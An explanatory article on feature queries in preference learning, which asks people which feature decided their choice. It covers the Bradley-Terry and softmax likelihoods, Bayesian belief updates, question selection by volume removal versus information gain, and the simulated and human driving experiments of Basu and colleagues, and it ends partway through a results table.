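# Asking people which features matter to their preferences

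## What a comparison leaves out and what a feature query adds

Preference learning means estimating what a person wants from the choices they make. A system usually does this by asking for comparisons, in which it shows the person two options and asks which one they prefer. Engineers use comparisons to adapt robots to their users and to train language models. Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018) point out in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* that demonstrating the desired behaviour instead can be hard, for instance when it means steering every joint of a robot arm, and that people may not know what they want until they see it. A feature query also asks which property of the options decided the choice, or how much each property matters.

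Suppose a passenger is training a self-driving car by choosing between two simulated trajectories, the courses the car could follow over the next few seconds. In trajectory A the car drives a little slower than in trajectory B, leaves more room to the other cars and stays nearer the middle of its lane. The passenger picks A. The car's software can record that A beats B, but the choice doesn't show which of the three differences mattered. When the car next passes a lorry, it could move towards the edge of its lane to leave more room, which would suit a passenger who chose A for the distance but not one who chose it for the lane position. Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, describe the same problem with mushrooms. A chef may care about taste and a collector about exotic looks, and a choice between two mushrooms need not show which of these motives was behind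 it.

### The weighted sum and the noisy choice

To draw conclusions from choices, researchers need a model of value and a model of error. For value, most of the work on robots uses a linear reward function, which gives option A the score

R(A) = w₁Φ₁(A) + w₂Φ₂(A) + … + w_dΦ_d(A)

where Φᵢ(A) is the amount of feature i in option A, wᵢ is the weight of that feature, and d is the number of features. Basu and colleagues used seven features for driving, among them speed, distance to other cars and closeness to the centre of the lane. Decision analysts, who usually call features attributes or criteria, work with the same sum. The Government Analysis Function (2024), in *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)*, a text for British civil servants, scores each option from 0 to 100 on every criterion and scales the weights so that they add up to 1.

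For error, the usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, a logistic formula for the probability that a person prefers A to B:

P(A over B) = exp(βR(A)) / [exp(βR(A)) + exp(βR(B))] = 1 / (1 + exp(−β[R(A) − R(B)]))

The rationality coefficient β sets how reliably people pick the option with the higher reward. At β = 0 they choose at random, and at very high β they almost always pick the better option. In between, they make more mistakes when the two options are closer in reward.

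The formula uses only the difference between the rewards, R(A) − R(B), which is a single sum over all the features. Two people with quite different tastes can have the same sum. In the table, which uses invented numbers on a common scale, one passenger cares mostly about distance and the other mostly about lane position.

| Feature | A minus B | Weight, passenger 1 | Contribution | Weight, passenger 2 | Contribution |
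|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | −0.2 | 0.2 | −0.04 | 0.2 | −0.04 |
| Distance to other cars | +0.4 | 0.7 | +0.28 | 0.1 | +0.04 |
| Lane position | +0.4 | 0.1 | +0.04 | 0.7 | +0.28 |
| Difference in reward | | | +0.28 | | +0.28 |

With β = 5, each passenger picks A with a probability of 0.80, so repeating this question even a hundred times would give the system no evidence about which passenger is in the car. A different pair of trajectories would help. If one offers 0.4 more distance, 0.4 less lane position and the same speed, its advantage is +0.24 for passenger 1 and −0.24 for passenger 2. Enough well-chosen comparisons can therefore determine the weights, and the main argument for feature queries is that they can do so with fewer questions. Here a single truthful answer, "distance" or "lane position", distinguishes the two passengers.

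A passenger who dislikes speed, with weights of −0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, also reaches +0.28. Some designers rule out this explanation in advance. Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021), in *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, defined each driving feature so that more of it is better and allowed no negative weights. This leaves fewer weights to search, but their speed feature peaks at a fixed target speed, so no permitted weight on it describes a passenger who would rather go slower than that.

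Using the weighted sum means assuming that the trade-off between two features stays the same whatever the level of a third. This assumption is wrong for a passenger who wants a wide gap at high speed but hardly notices the gap in a traffic jam, unless the designer adds a feature that combines speed and distance. According to the Government Analysis Function, a practical symptom is that people hesitate to state a preference and answer that "it depends" on something else. Peng and colleagues concede a deeper failure, in which a person prefers a football to a basketball but has no separate preferences about bounciness, colour or size. That person would have no good answer to a feature query.

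### Why a weight needs a range

The statement "price matters more than comfort to this buyer" has no definite meaning until we know how much the prices and comfort levels differ. Suppose a car buyer loses 1 point of value for every £100 of price and gains 10 points going from the least to the most comfortable car on the list.

- Prices differ by up to £300: price is worth 3 points and comfort 10, so the weights are 0.23 and 0.77.
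- Prices differ by up to £3,000: price is worth 30 points and comfort 10, so the weights are 0.75 and 0.25.

The buyer's tastes are identical in both lines. For this reason, the Government Analysis Function rejects weights that people assign from the names of the criteria alone. For example, safety tends to receive a very high weight because everyone regards it as important, even where the best and worst options are almost equally safe. The Government Analysis Function prescribes swing weighting instead. People imagine an option that is at its worst on every criterion, consider how much it would be worth to raise each one from worst to best, rank these swings by value, and then assign numbers to them.

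For the same reason, a person can give different answers to "Which feature matters most to you?" and "Which feature decided this choice?" The first answer depends on the weights over some general range, while the second depends on each weight multiplied by the difference between these two options. Passenger 1 gives distance a weight of 0.7 and speed a weight of 0.2. If two trajectories differ by 0.05 in distance and by 0.5 in speed, distance contributes 0.035 and speed 0.10, so speed is the decisive feature. The passenger can consistently answer "distance" to the first question and "speed" to the second, and a system that treats the two answers as interchangeable will learn the wrong weights.

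### Forms of the question

Researchers have put feature queries in at least six forms, and the answers narrow down the weights in different ways.

| Form | Example | What the answer constrains |
|---|---|---|
| Name the decisive feature | "Which difference decided it?" | The size of one weight relative to each of the others |
| Compare feature by feature | "Which speed do you prefer? Which lane position?" | Which direction is better on each feature |
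| Rank the features | "Put these three in order of importance." | The order of the weights over a stated range |
| Give numbers | "Divide 100 points among the three." | The ratios between the weights |
| Write a reason | "Why did you pick A?" | Nothing until a person or program translates the text into features |
| Correct the system's guess | "Did you pick A for the distance?" | One candidate reason, or more if the person supplies the right one |

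When a person names feature f as decisive, the answer gives a set of inequalities. If all weights are positive or zero, w_f × |Φ_f(A) − Φ_f(B)| is at least as large as the same product for every other feature. In the opening example, "distance" implies that the weight of distance is at least equal to that of lane position, since both features differ by 0.4, and at least half that of speed, which differs by 0.2. The inequalities don't determine how far the weight of distance exceeds these minimums. For example, weights of 0.36 for distance, 0.34 for lane position and 0.30 for speed fit the answer as well as passenger 1's weights do.

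Feature-by-feature comparisons are useful when people disagree about which direction is better. For example, Peng and colleagues ask whether a person prefers the size of mushroom A or that of mushroom B. The same kind of question about price reveals little, because almost everyone prefers to pay less. For any feature, the answer doesn't show how much the feature matters to the person. Numerical ratings would show this directly, but according to the Government Analysis Function, direct ratings of strength of preference have limited repeatability, while answers about order tend to be highly repeatable, which is why people rank the swings before rating them.

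Most of these forms rely on a list of features, which may omit one that matters to the person. Katz and colleagues showed 15 licensed drivers 100 pairs of trajectories each, fitted a reward function with four hand-written features, and then added a feature that a neural network learned from the same choices. On 75 further pairs, the extra feature improved the prediction of choices for 14 of the 15 drivers, with gains from 2% to 21%. The drivers with the largest gains were evidently responding to something outside the four features, and a question that offered only those four would have pushed them towards a substitute. People can bring up a missing feature if they are allowed to write a reason or type in a correction.

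### How much an answer can tell

One bit is the information that halves a set of equally likely possibilities, and the answer to a question with n possible answers carries at most log₂(n) bits. A choice between two options carries at most 1 bit. Naming one feature out of seven carries at most log₂(7), or about 2.8 bits, so a comparison and a feature query together carry at most about 3.8 bits. A complete ranking of seven features has 5,040 possible outcomes and carries at most 12.3 bits, but it takes the person much more effort. Singling out one set of weights among a thousand equally likely candidates takes about 10 bits, which means at least ten comparisons, or at least three questions that combine a comparison with a feature query.

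Real answers carry less information than these limits allow because they are noisy and partly predictable. If people pick the worse option 20% of the time, a comparison that could have carried 1 bit carries at most 0.28 bits. When the system is already 90% sure of the answer, even an error-free comparison adds only 0.47 bits on average.

The two parts of a combined question can also overlap, to a degree that depends on the pair. Assume that every passenger likes more distance and a central lane position, and that nobody makes mistakes. If A is better on both and the trajectories are otherwise equal, everyone picks A, so the comparison adds nothing. The feature query can still add up to 1 bit by showing whether distance or lane position matters more. If A is better on distance and B on lane position, the choice already shows which feature matters more, and the feature query repeats it. A feature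 query therefore adds most where several differences favour the same option, as in the opening example.

### Where the question came from

Feature queries were used before people applied them to learning reward functions. Researchers in information retrieval had asked users to mark single words as relevant to a search. Raghavan, Madani and Jones (2006), in *Active Learning with Feedback on Both Features and Instances*, then brought such questions into the training of text classifiers. They knew of no earlier work in active learning, where a program chooses its own training questions, that asked people about anything except whole examples. In their design, the user labels a document, then ticks which of ten words or short phrases help tell the categories apart. The program multiplies the counts of the ticked words by ten before retraining, so the classifier relies on them more.

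People were fairly good at picking out predictive features. On average they found 65% of the 20 most predictive features, and 58% of the features they ticked were among those 20. A classifier trained on 50 labelled documents scored 38% and 35%. People took 2.8 seconds on average to judge a feature and 14.3 to judge a document. In simulations that replayed these recorded judgements, the F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, rose after seven documents from 0.49 to 0.60 for telling baseball from hockey, and from 0.04 to 0.60 for news about Hurricane Mitch. In the hurricane task, feature questions beyond the tenth round brought little further gain. Some errors came from gaps in knowledge. One participant passed over "ct", a strong sign of an earnings report, because she did not realise that it stood for cents.

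In the workshop paper *Active Learning with Mixed Query Types in Learning from Demonstration*, Cakmak and Thomaz applied the idea to robots that learn a skill from human examples. They followed it with two experiments in *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions* (2012). In one, 12 people watched videos of four simple tasks and asked questions before trying the tasks themselves. Of their questions, 82% concerned features, but Cakmak and Thomaz counted any question about a general aspect of the task as a feature question. Only 28% of the feature questions, a little under a quarter of all questions, asked directly whether something mattered. The rest were mostly about which values were allowed.

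In the other experiment, 18 people taught a humanoid robot to pour and to add salt, and the robot asked them scripted questions. Thirteen ranked its feature queries as the smartest kind of question. Ten found it easiest to judge whether a movement the robot had performed was correct, and five found the feature queries easiest, but this difference was too small to be statistically reliable. The robot asked each kind of question about only one skill, so the rankings may partly reflect the skills. One participant could not answer yes or no when asked whether the robot could pour from different heights, because "it depended". This is the warning sign that decision analysts look for.

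Basu and colleagues, who cite both lines of work, then applied the question to preferences. After each comparison of two driving trajectories, their system asks which feature was most responsible for the choice. These answers can't be checked the way Raghavan and colleagues could check a ticked word against a full collection of labelled documents, because there is no record of why a passenger preferred one trajectory to another, and people can be wrong about their own reasons.

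## How naming the decisive feature updates a robot's estimate

Passengers can make mistakes both in choosing a trajectory and in explaining the choice, so Basu and colleagues treat both answers as noisy evidence about the weights. Their system keeps a belief, which is a probability for each set of weights the passenger might have. After each answer, it raises the probability of the weights that make that answer likely and lowers that of the others. This update requires an observation model for each kind of question.

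### The update and the two likelihoods

Let b(w) be the current probability of the weights w, q the question and a the answer. The question consists of a traffic situation and two trajectories, A and B. Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

b′(w) = b(w) P(a | w, q) / Σᵥ b(v) P(a | v, q)

P(a | w, q) is the likelihood, the probability that a passenger with weights w gives answer a. The sum in the denominator runs over every candidate set of weights v and only makes the new probabilities add up to 1. If two candidates make an answer equally likely, that answer doesn't change their relative odds. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) note in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* that the exact calculation is often infeasible, so researchers approximate it or keep only the best-fitting reward function.

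For the comparison, the likelihood P(A | w, q) is the Bradley-Terry formula of the previous section. Its rationality coefficient is β_C here, because the feature query has a separate one, β_F. For a trajectory, each feature value Φ is the total over all its time steps. For the feature query, the likelihood is

P(f | w, q) = exp(β_F w_f |Φ_f(A) − Φ_f(B)|) / Σᵢ exp(β_F wᵢ |Φᵢ(A) − Φᵢ(B)|)

Here f is the feature the passenger names, w_f is its weight, and the sum runs over all the features on the list. The vertical bars give the size of the difference, regardless of which trajectory has more of the feature. Weight times difference is the feature's contribution to the gap in reward, and β_F sets how reliably people name the feature with the largest contribution. This formula is a softmax, which turns a list of scores into probabilities. A feature on which the two trajectories are identical still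 has a numerator of exp(0) = 1, so the formula leaves some probability that a passenger names it by mistake.

Jeon and colleagues later proposed a general scheme that translates each kind of human input into trajectories and scores the input by the reward of those trajectories. A feature's name doesn't correspond to anything the car could do, so it has no reward of its own. Basu and colleagues instead score the name by the feature's contribution.

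To combine the two answers, they multiply the likelihoods:

P(A, f | w, q) = P(A | w, q) × P(f | w, q)

The feature formula goes wrong when a weight is negative. The passenger from the previous section dislikes speed, with a weight of −0.6 for speed and 0.2 each for distance and lane position. Trajectory A was 0.2 lower on speed and 0.4 higher on the other two features, so speed contributes 0.12 in A's favour, and distance and lane position contribute 0.08 each. But −0.6 × |−0.2| is −0.12, so with β_F = 2.5 the formula makes speed the least likely answer, at 23%. Taking the absolute value of the whole product, |w_f × (Φ_f(A) − Φ_f(B))|, makes speed the most likely answer, at 36%. Basu and colleagues place the bars this way in the formula they use to estimate β_F from people's answers, and any system that allows negative weights needs this version.

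### Three candidate passengers

Suppose the system starts with only three possible sets of weights, all equally likely. One is for a passenger who cares mainly about distance to other cars, one for a passenger who likes speed, and one for a passenger who cares about lane position. Trajectory A has 1 unit more distance than B, 1 unit less speed and 1 unit more of the lane feature, so A minus B is (1, −1, 1). The coefficients are β_C = 5 and β_F = 2.5, values that Basu and colleagues used in simulations.

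| | Distance passenger | Speed passenger | Lane passenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights (distance, speed, lane) | (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) | (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.2, 0.7) |
| Belief before the question | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| R(A) − R(B) | 0.6 | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| Likelihood of "A" | 0.953 | 0.119 | 0.953 |
| Belief after "A" | 0.471 | 0.059 | 0.471 |
| Likelihood of "distance" | 0.662 | 0.190 | 0.148 |
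| Belief after "A" and "distance" | 0.794 | 0.028 | 0.177 |

The answer "A" counts heavily against the speed passenger, who would have picked B 88% of the time, but it doesn't distinguish between the distance and lane passengers. A's lead is 0.7 − 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.6 for the distance passenger and 0.1 − 0.2 + 0.7 = 0.6 for the lane passenger. Both are therefore equally likely to answer "A" whatever the value of β_C, and the odds between them stay at 1 to 1.

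The feature likelihood depends on each feature's separate contribution, which equals its weight here because all three differences have size 1. For the distance passenger, the scores are exp(1.75) = 5.75 for distance, exp(0.5) = 1.65 for speed and exp(0.25) = 1.28 for lane position, which add up to 8.69. This passenger names distance with probability 5.75/8.69 = 0.662. The lane passenger gives distance a weight of only 0.1 and names it with probability 1.28/8.69 = 0.148. The distance passenger is therefore about 4.5 times as likely to answer "distance", so that answer moves the odds from even to about 4.5 to 1 in favor of the distance passenger.

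The lane passenger still has a probability of 0.177 because the model assumes that people give mistaken reasons fairly often. If the passenger gives the same two answers about another pair of trajectories with the same differences, the probability of the distance passenger rises to 0.951.

### How much each answer counts

The result depends strongly on β_F. When β_F is 0, people name features at random, so the answer "distance" leaves the probability of the distance passenger at 0.471. The probability is 0.794 when β_F is 2.5 and 0.892 when β_F is 3.8. As β_F grows without limit, the probability approaches 1 and the softmax turns into the strict inequalities of the previous section, under which only the distance passenger could have answered "distance".

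Basu and colleagues estimated the coefficients in a pilot study with a few people. They first estimated each person's weights, then asked further questions in other traffic situations and chose the coefficients that made the recorded answers most probable. They found a β_F of 3.8 for feature answers. For comparisons, β_C averaged 1.6 when people answered comparisons alone and 5.65 when a feature query came with each one. On the scale of the example, where A leads by 0.6, a person would pick the better trajectory 72% of the time with the lower β_C and 97% with the higher one. They suggest that the comparisons themselves were easier in the combined questions, because their selection method favoured pairs that differed in only a few features.

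These coefficients don't carry over to other systems. If an engineer rescales the features so that every difference doubles, the coefficients must halve to describe the same behaviour. They also depend on the estimated weights. If those weights are wrong, answers that fit the person's real weights will look like mistakes and lower the coefficients.

In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022), Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues studied how a wrong coefficient affects learning from demonstrations, comparisons and emergency stops. They recommend fitting a separate coefficient to each type of input, and found that setting it too high does more harm than setting it too low. The true reward function remains among the best-fitting ones at any coefficient if the person never errs, but if they do err, its likelihood falls exponentially as the coefficient rises. Ghosal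 and colleagues didn't test feature queries, but this argument relies only on the softmax form, so it should apply to them too. It supports Basu and colleagues' choice to simulate with a coefficient of 2.5 when their pilot had suggested 3.8.

Ghosal and colleagues measured the coefficient by giving people four known reward functions and asking them to respond five times under each, as if it were their own. A designer could calibrate feature queries the same way, but the test would measure how well people apply weights they were given, which may be easier than knowing what decided their own choice.

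A single β_C also implies that passengers pay equal attention to every feature. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, drop this assumption by giving each feature its own coefficient in the comparison formula. Before the comparison, their robot names the features it is unsure about and asks the person to concentrate on them, instead of asking which feature decided the choice. It then sets the coefficients of all the other features to zero, which removes them from the calculation.

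This instruction yields a different kind of evidence. In the example, a passenger who looks only at distance picks A with probability 0.97 if distance has a weight of 0.7, and 0.62 if it has a weight of 0.1. The answer "A" then raises the probability of the distance passenger only from 0.333 to 0.418, because all three candidates like more distance. In a study with 12 people, Merker and colleagues' robots learned better rewards when they gave such instructions. But in simulations with one poorly taught feature, guided answers helped at first and then made the estimate worse, because they gave no information about how to balance that feature against the others.

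### Treating the two answers as independent

Basu and colleagues multiply the two likelihoods, which assumes that the answers are conditionally independent given the passenger's weights. Once we know the weights, learning whether the passenger chose A or B doesn't change the probability that they name distance. Researchers often make this assumption when they combine different kinds of input. Jeon and colleagues use it in their general scheme, and *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Mehta and Losey, 2022) describes it as standard for combining these three inputs when the features are known.

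Basu and colleagues call independence a design choice, and its main benefit is that a feature answer can still be useful when the comparison is wrong. Suppose the distance passenger picks B by mistake but still names distance. The comparison misleads the system, but "distance" shifts the odds between the distance and lane passengers by a factor of 4.5, just as it would after "A". Independence also lets the system update on the comparison alone when a passenger replies "I don't know" to the feature query. Basu and colleagues expect this reply when all the features are about equally likely answers. They used a pilot to set the margin at 0.066, so with three features each probability would lie between roughly 0.27 and 0.40.

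The formula ignores which trajectory a feature favours, and this can mislead the system. For a passenger with weights of 0.40 for distance, 0.45 for speed and 0.15 for lane position, A leads by 0.10 in the example. This passenger will usually pick A, although speed, the largest single contribution, favours B. The formula makes "speed" the most likely answer, at 42%, against 37% for "distance". That is reasonable if the passenger takes the question to be about the difference between the trajectories. But a passenger who takes it to mean "Why did you pick A?" will name distance, and the system will count this as evidence that distance has a higher weight than speed.

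Basu and colleagues mention an alternative that avoids this by conditioning the feature answer on the choice. A feature is then a probable answer only if its signed weighted difference favours the chosen trajectory. They describe this in one sentence and give no formula, but one simple version removes the features that favour the rejected trajectory from the softmax. In the example, only distance and lane position remain after the answer "A".

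| | Distance passenger | Speed passenger | Lane passenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief after "A" | 0.471 | 0.059 | 0.471 |
| After "distance", independent answers | 0.794 | 0.028 | 0.177 |
| After "distance", conditioned on the choice | 0.764 | 0.066 | 0.170 |

The odds between the distance and lane passengers are the same in both versions, but the speed passenger's probability changes differently. If the answers are independent, the speed passenger would probably have named speed, so the answer "distance" lowers their probability. In the conditioned version, a speed passenger who picked A by mistake can't give speed as the reason, and "distance" slightly raises their probability.

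The conditioned version loses the benefit described above. After a mistaken "B", speed is the only permitted reason, so the answer "distance" has a probability of zero for all three passengers and the system has to discard it. Which version is better therefore depends on how often people defend a mistaken choice rather than name the feature they care about most. Basu and colleagues report no test comparing the two versions.

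Neither version accounts for mistakes that share a cause. A passenger who overlooks a car in the simulation may misjudge the trajectories and then give a reason that fits the misjudgement. Multiplying the likelihoods counts the oversight as two pieces of evidence, which makes the system too sure of the wrong weights.

### The list of features

The calculation requires a list of features before the first question. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) say in *Robots That Know What to Ask* that engineers can write this list by hand, learn the features from data or have a language model generate them. *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions* (2025) judges a feature set by whether it is complete, whether a weighted sum of its features is enough to model a preference, whether it is small, and whether people can understand an explanation of the features. A feature query depends on this last criterion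 because the passenger has to recognise the features by name, whereas a comparison only requires the passenger to watch two trajectories. Basu and colleagues acknowledge that people could recognise their driving features by name but won't always be able to recognise features that a neural network learns from sensor data.

The features should also be distinct. Basu and colleagues' list of driving features includes both closeness to the centre of the lane and distance from the edge of the road, which often change together. Suppose these two contribute 0.3 each to a choice and distance to other cars contributes 0.4. The passenger may feel that the car's position on the road decided the choice, because the two position features total 0.6, but the formula makes distance to other cars the most likely answer.

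A complete list of features is the hardest condition to meet, and *Aligning Robot and Human Representations* (2023) calls it unrealistic to specify in advance every feature that may matter to a person. Mehta and Losey simulated 500 people whose preferences depended on three features. When the learning method had all three, it did better than a neural network that learned without a feature list. When one feature was missing, the method's behaviour got worse as it received more comparisons, because it treated each answer as information about the two features it had.

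In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) trace this kind of failure to Bayesian updating itself, which compares the candidates with one another without checking whether any of them is adequate. Their robot therefore estimates the rationality coefficient together with the weights. If no set of weights explains what the person does, the estimated coefficient drops and the robot learns less from that demonstration or correction. They concede that the robot can still mistake a missing feature for ordinary noise. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020) lets the person teach the robot a missing feature by guiding its arm from positions where the feature is strong to positions where it is absent.

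The feature query of Basu and colleagues has no such option. If a passenger chose A because it brakes more gently, but braking isn't on the list, the passenger has to name another feature or reply "I don't know". Even after "I don't know", the system attributes the choice of A to the listed features.

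## Choosing the next question, and what the driving experiments found

How quickly the system learns also depends on which two trajectories the passenger sees. Basu and colleagues call a comparison and a feature query about the same pair a "rich query", and their system picks each pair from a pool of 7,000. To build the pool, they sampled reward functions, discarded implausible ones, such as those that reward crashing, and kept 19. They then computed the best trajectory under each function in 40 traffic situations. Each question therefore shows the passenger two trajectories that are each the best under one of these reward functions.

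### Expected volume removed

When answer a to question q arrives, the system multiplies the probability of each set of weights w by the likelihood P(a | w, q), which is at most 1. Some probability disappears in this step, before the system rescales the rest to add up to 1. The lost amount is the volume removed:

V(q, a) = Σ_w b(w) [1 − P(a | w, q)]

The system has to choose the question before it knows the answer. It therefore weights the volume for each possible answer by the probability it currently gives that answer, P(a | q) = Σ_w b(w) P(a | w, q), and picks the question with the highest total:

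max over q of Σₐ P(a | q) V(q, a)

For a rich query, the sum runs over every combination of a trajectory and a feature, so seven features give 14 possible answers. Since V(q, a) equals 1 − P(a | q), the total is 1 minus the sum of the squared answer probabilities. It is highest when the system assigns every answer the same probability, reaching 0.5 for a comparison and 13/14, or about 0.93, for a rich query.

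This rule can fail because a person's answer can be unpredictable even when it has nothing to do with their weights. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) proved in *Asking Easy Questions* that comparing two identical trajectories maximises the rule's objective, although the answer carries no information. In their example, a robot has to learn how fast its user wants it to move, from 0 to 10 metres per second. Volume removal splits the range in half, so the robot asks the user to choose between 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second, which the user can't tell apart. Their proof concerns comparisons, but the same argument works for rich queries. If the trajectories are identical, every feature difference is zero, so the feature formula makes all seven features equally likely and each of the 14 answers has probability 1/14.

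### Information gain

Bıyık and colleagues recommend choosing the question with the highest information gain instead:

I(q) = H(a | q) − Σ_w b(w) H(a | w, q)

H is the entropy, which measures in bits how unpredictable an answer is. The first term is the system's uncertainty about what the person will say. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the person's weights were known, averaged over the candidates. For identical trajectories the two terms are equal, so the gain is zero. The highest gains come from questions whose answers the system can't predict but the person can give with confidence.

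The table shows how much the two rules can differ for the three candidate passengers from the previous section. It uses the same coefficients as before (β_C = 5, β_F = 2.5) and equal starting probabilities.

| A minus B (distance, speed, lane) | Volume removed, comparison | Volume removed, rich query | Information, comparison | Information, rich query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 0.500 | 0.833 | 0 bits | 0 bits |
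| (0.1, −0.1, 0.1) | 0.498 | 0.833 | 0.01 bits | 0.01 bits |
| (1, −1, 1) | 0.439 | 0.791 | 0.55 bits | 0.77 bits |

Volume removal gives the lowest score to the only pair worth asking about. It ranks comparisons differently from information gain because people's answers are noisy. If people never made mistakes, the second term of the information gain would be zero, and both rules would rank comparisons in the same order.

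In simulations with 100 random reward functions, Bıyık and colleagues found that information gain led to faster learning than volume removal in all four of their environments. They then asked each participant 30 questions, 15 chosen by each rule and mixed in random order. Fifteen people took part in two simulated tasks, driving and tossing an object into a basket, and 12 worked with a real robot arm. Participants found the information-gain questions easier in all three tasks. In the two simulated tasks, they also preferred the behaviour the robot had learned from those questions. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) reports the same outcome with the same design of 15 questions per rule, so it adds little independent evidence. Both works tested plain comparisons.

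Basu and colleagues mention information gain as an alternative but used volume removal throughout. Their pool offers some protection, because two of its trajectories are identical only when two reward functions lead to the same driving. But they report that their method selected pairs with small overall feature differences, as we would expect from the table. We don't know how well rich queries would have performed against comparisons if information gain had chosen both. Merker and colleagues used information gain, but without feature queries.

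Both rules choose one question at a time because finding the best full sequence is generally too hard to compute. A designer can also fix the schedule before collecting any answers. *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* (Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues, 2024) does this for language-model data by computing how often to ask each question.

### Simulated passengers

Basu and colleagues first tested rich queries on simulated passengers. They took 20 sets of true weights over the seven driving features, generated answers from them and let each method ask up to 40 questions. They then measured the result in four ways:

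- The probability that the system gives to the true weights.
- The total probability of all weights close to the true ones, meaning that their dot product with the true weights is above 0.9. The dot product measures how closely two sets of weights agree.
- The dot product of the true weights and the ones the system considers most probable.
- Regret, the true reward that the passenger loses when the car drives by the most probable weights instead of the true ones, averaged over test situations.

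In the first experiment, the simulated passengers made no mistakes, and the system assumed they made none. Rich queries did better on all four measures, though by very different margins. The last column gives partial eta squared, calculated from each F statistic, which is roughly the share of the variation explained by the type of question after setting aside the other modelled influences.

| Measure | F(1, 778) | p | Partial eta squared |
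|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the true weights | 374.02 | < .0001 | 0.32 |
| Probability of close weights | 33.60 | < .0001 | 0.04 |
| Dot product | 4.89 | .02 | 0.006 |
| Regret | 10.14 | < .01 | 0.01 |

The feature answers mainly raised the probability the system assigned to the right weights. They had much less effect on the weights it ranked as most probable, which determine how the car drives. The dot product improved so little that the result is barely statistically significant. Regret, the one measure of the driving itself, improved more reliably, but the type of question explains only about 1% of its variation.

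The second experiment used noisy passengers, with 100 runs for each set of true weights. Rich queries again did better on all four measures, with F above 335 and p below .0001 for each. These tests had about 100,000 degrees of freedom, so even a small difference would have been significant, and an F of 335 corresponds to a partial eta squared of only 0.003.

It's also unclear how much of this advantage came from the feature answers. Because the pilot study had found a higher rationality coefficient for comparisons paired with a feature query, Basu and colleagues gave their simulated passengers a separate coefficient for each method. If the rich-query passengers had the higher one, they also chose between trajectories more reliably, which alone would speed up learning. However, the caption of one graph gives the coefficients in the opposite order, 5 for comparisons alone and 2 for rich queries.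 If the caption is right, rich queries led to faster learning even though their comparisons were less reliable.

The pilot result surprised Basu and colleagues, who suspected that the pairs in the rich queries were easier to compare. Participants also felt that the feature queries helped them compare, rating that statement 6.0 out of 7 on average. But the coefficient multiplies the difference in reward, and the selected pairs had small differences. The pilot's coefficients were 5.65 with feature queries and 1.6 without. If the rewards in the rich queries were about 3.5 times closer together than those in the plain comparisons, both coefficients would imply the same proportion of correct choices. Basu and colleagues don't report that proportion, so we can't tell whether people made fewer mistakes.

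A further experiment tested what happens when passengers are worse at naming features than the system assumes. The system kept its assumed β_F of 2.5 while the simulated passengers' feature answers ranged from random to perfect. With random answers, the system learned about as well as it did from comparisons alone, and it improved steadily as the answers got better. The system treats even random answers as evidence, so it seems reassuring that they did little damage. However, the simulated passengers made no mistakes in their comparisons, and a steady supply of correct comparisons can outweigh misleading answers. Basu and colleagues didn't test noisy comparisons together with feature answers that were less reliable than the system assumed, which is the case a designer would worry about.

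All of these passengers also answered according to the formulas the system used to interpret their answers, and their preferences depended only on features on the system's list. The simulations therefore show how much feature answers can help if the observation model is right apart from its noise level.

### Allowing "I don't know"

Basu and colleagues also ran simulations in which passengers could skip the feature query. With seven features and the margin from the pilot, a simulated passenger skipped when every feature's probability was between about 0.08 and 0.21.

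They tested two versions of this. In one, passengers could skip, but the system ignored this when selecting questions. In the other, it predicted which candidates would skip and counted only the volume that the comparison would remove in those cases. The results after 40 questions are averages over 100 runs, but all use a single set of true weights.

| | Probability of the true weights | Probability of close weights |
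|---|---|---|
| No skipping | 0.012 | 0.6 |
| Skipping allowed, selection ignores it | 0.016 | 0.8 or 0.9 |
| Skipping allowed, selection predicts it | 0.003 | 0.23 |

Basu and colleagues give the middle figure for close weights as 0.8 in one place and 0.9 in another. Either way, skipping helped, presumably because it removed the answers closest to guesses. But when the system predicted the skips, it did about as badly as it would have without feature queries. Basu and colleagues had expected a better model of the passenger to improve learning, and they suggest that volume removal interacts poorly with such a model.

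One possible explanation is how the selection rule scores questions. A question that the passenger is predicted to skip can score at most 0.5, the maximum for a comparison, while a rich query that is answered can score up to 0.93. The rule therefore avoids questions that people would skip, but among the rest, those with unpredictable answers still score higher. A pair just outside the margin, where the most likely feature has a probability of 0.22, scores very well, even though the passenger has to answer almost at random. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation, for instance by repeating the experiment with information gain.

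The system also ignores the evidence in a skip, because it updates only on the comparison. Under the skipping rule, a passenger can say "I don't know" only if all the features contribute about equally for them, so a skip would rule out many sets of weights.

Bıyık and colleagues had better results when they let people answer "About Equal" to a comparison and accounted for that answer in both question selection and the update. Their model gives this answer a probability of (exp(2δ) − 1) P(A) P(B), where δ is the smallest difference in reward that a person notices. With δ = 1 and two equally good trajectories, the model predicts "About Equal" 46% of the time and each trajectory 27% of the time. In simulations, adding this option reduced the number of wrong answers and sped up learning under both selection rules. The system did worse in three of the four environments when it discarded the "About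 Equal" answers, and about the same in the fourth. So modelling indecision isn't harmful in itself, although these experiments used comparisons, not feature queries.

### Ten students

For the test with real people, Basu and colleagues recruited 10 undergraduate and graduate students with at least a year of driving experience. Each answered 20 comparisons and 20 rich queries, and could skip questions. The system learned a separate reward function from each set of answers. Nobody knows a real person's true weights, so the participants judged the resulting driving. In 10 test situations, each participant saw the best trajectory under each of the two reward functions, chose one and rated both.

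They chose the trajectory from the rich queries 74% of the time. They also rated it higher on all four questions:

| The trajectory … | F(1, 175) | p |
|---|---|---|
| matches what I want the car to do | 11.52 | < .001 |
| is what I would expect the car to do | 10.00 | < .01 |
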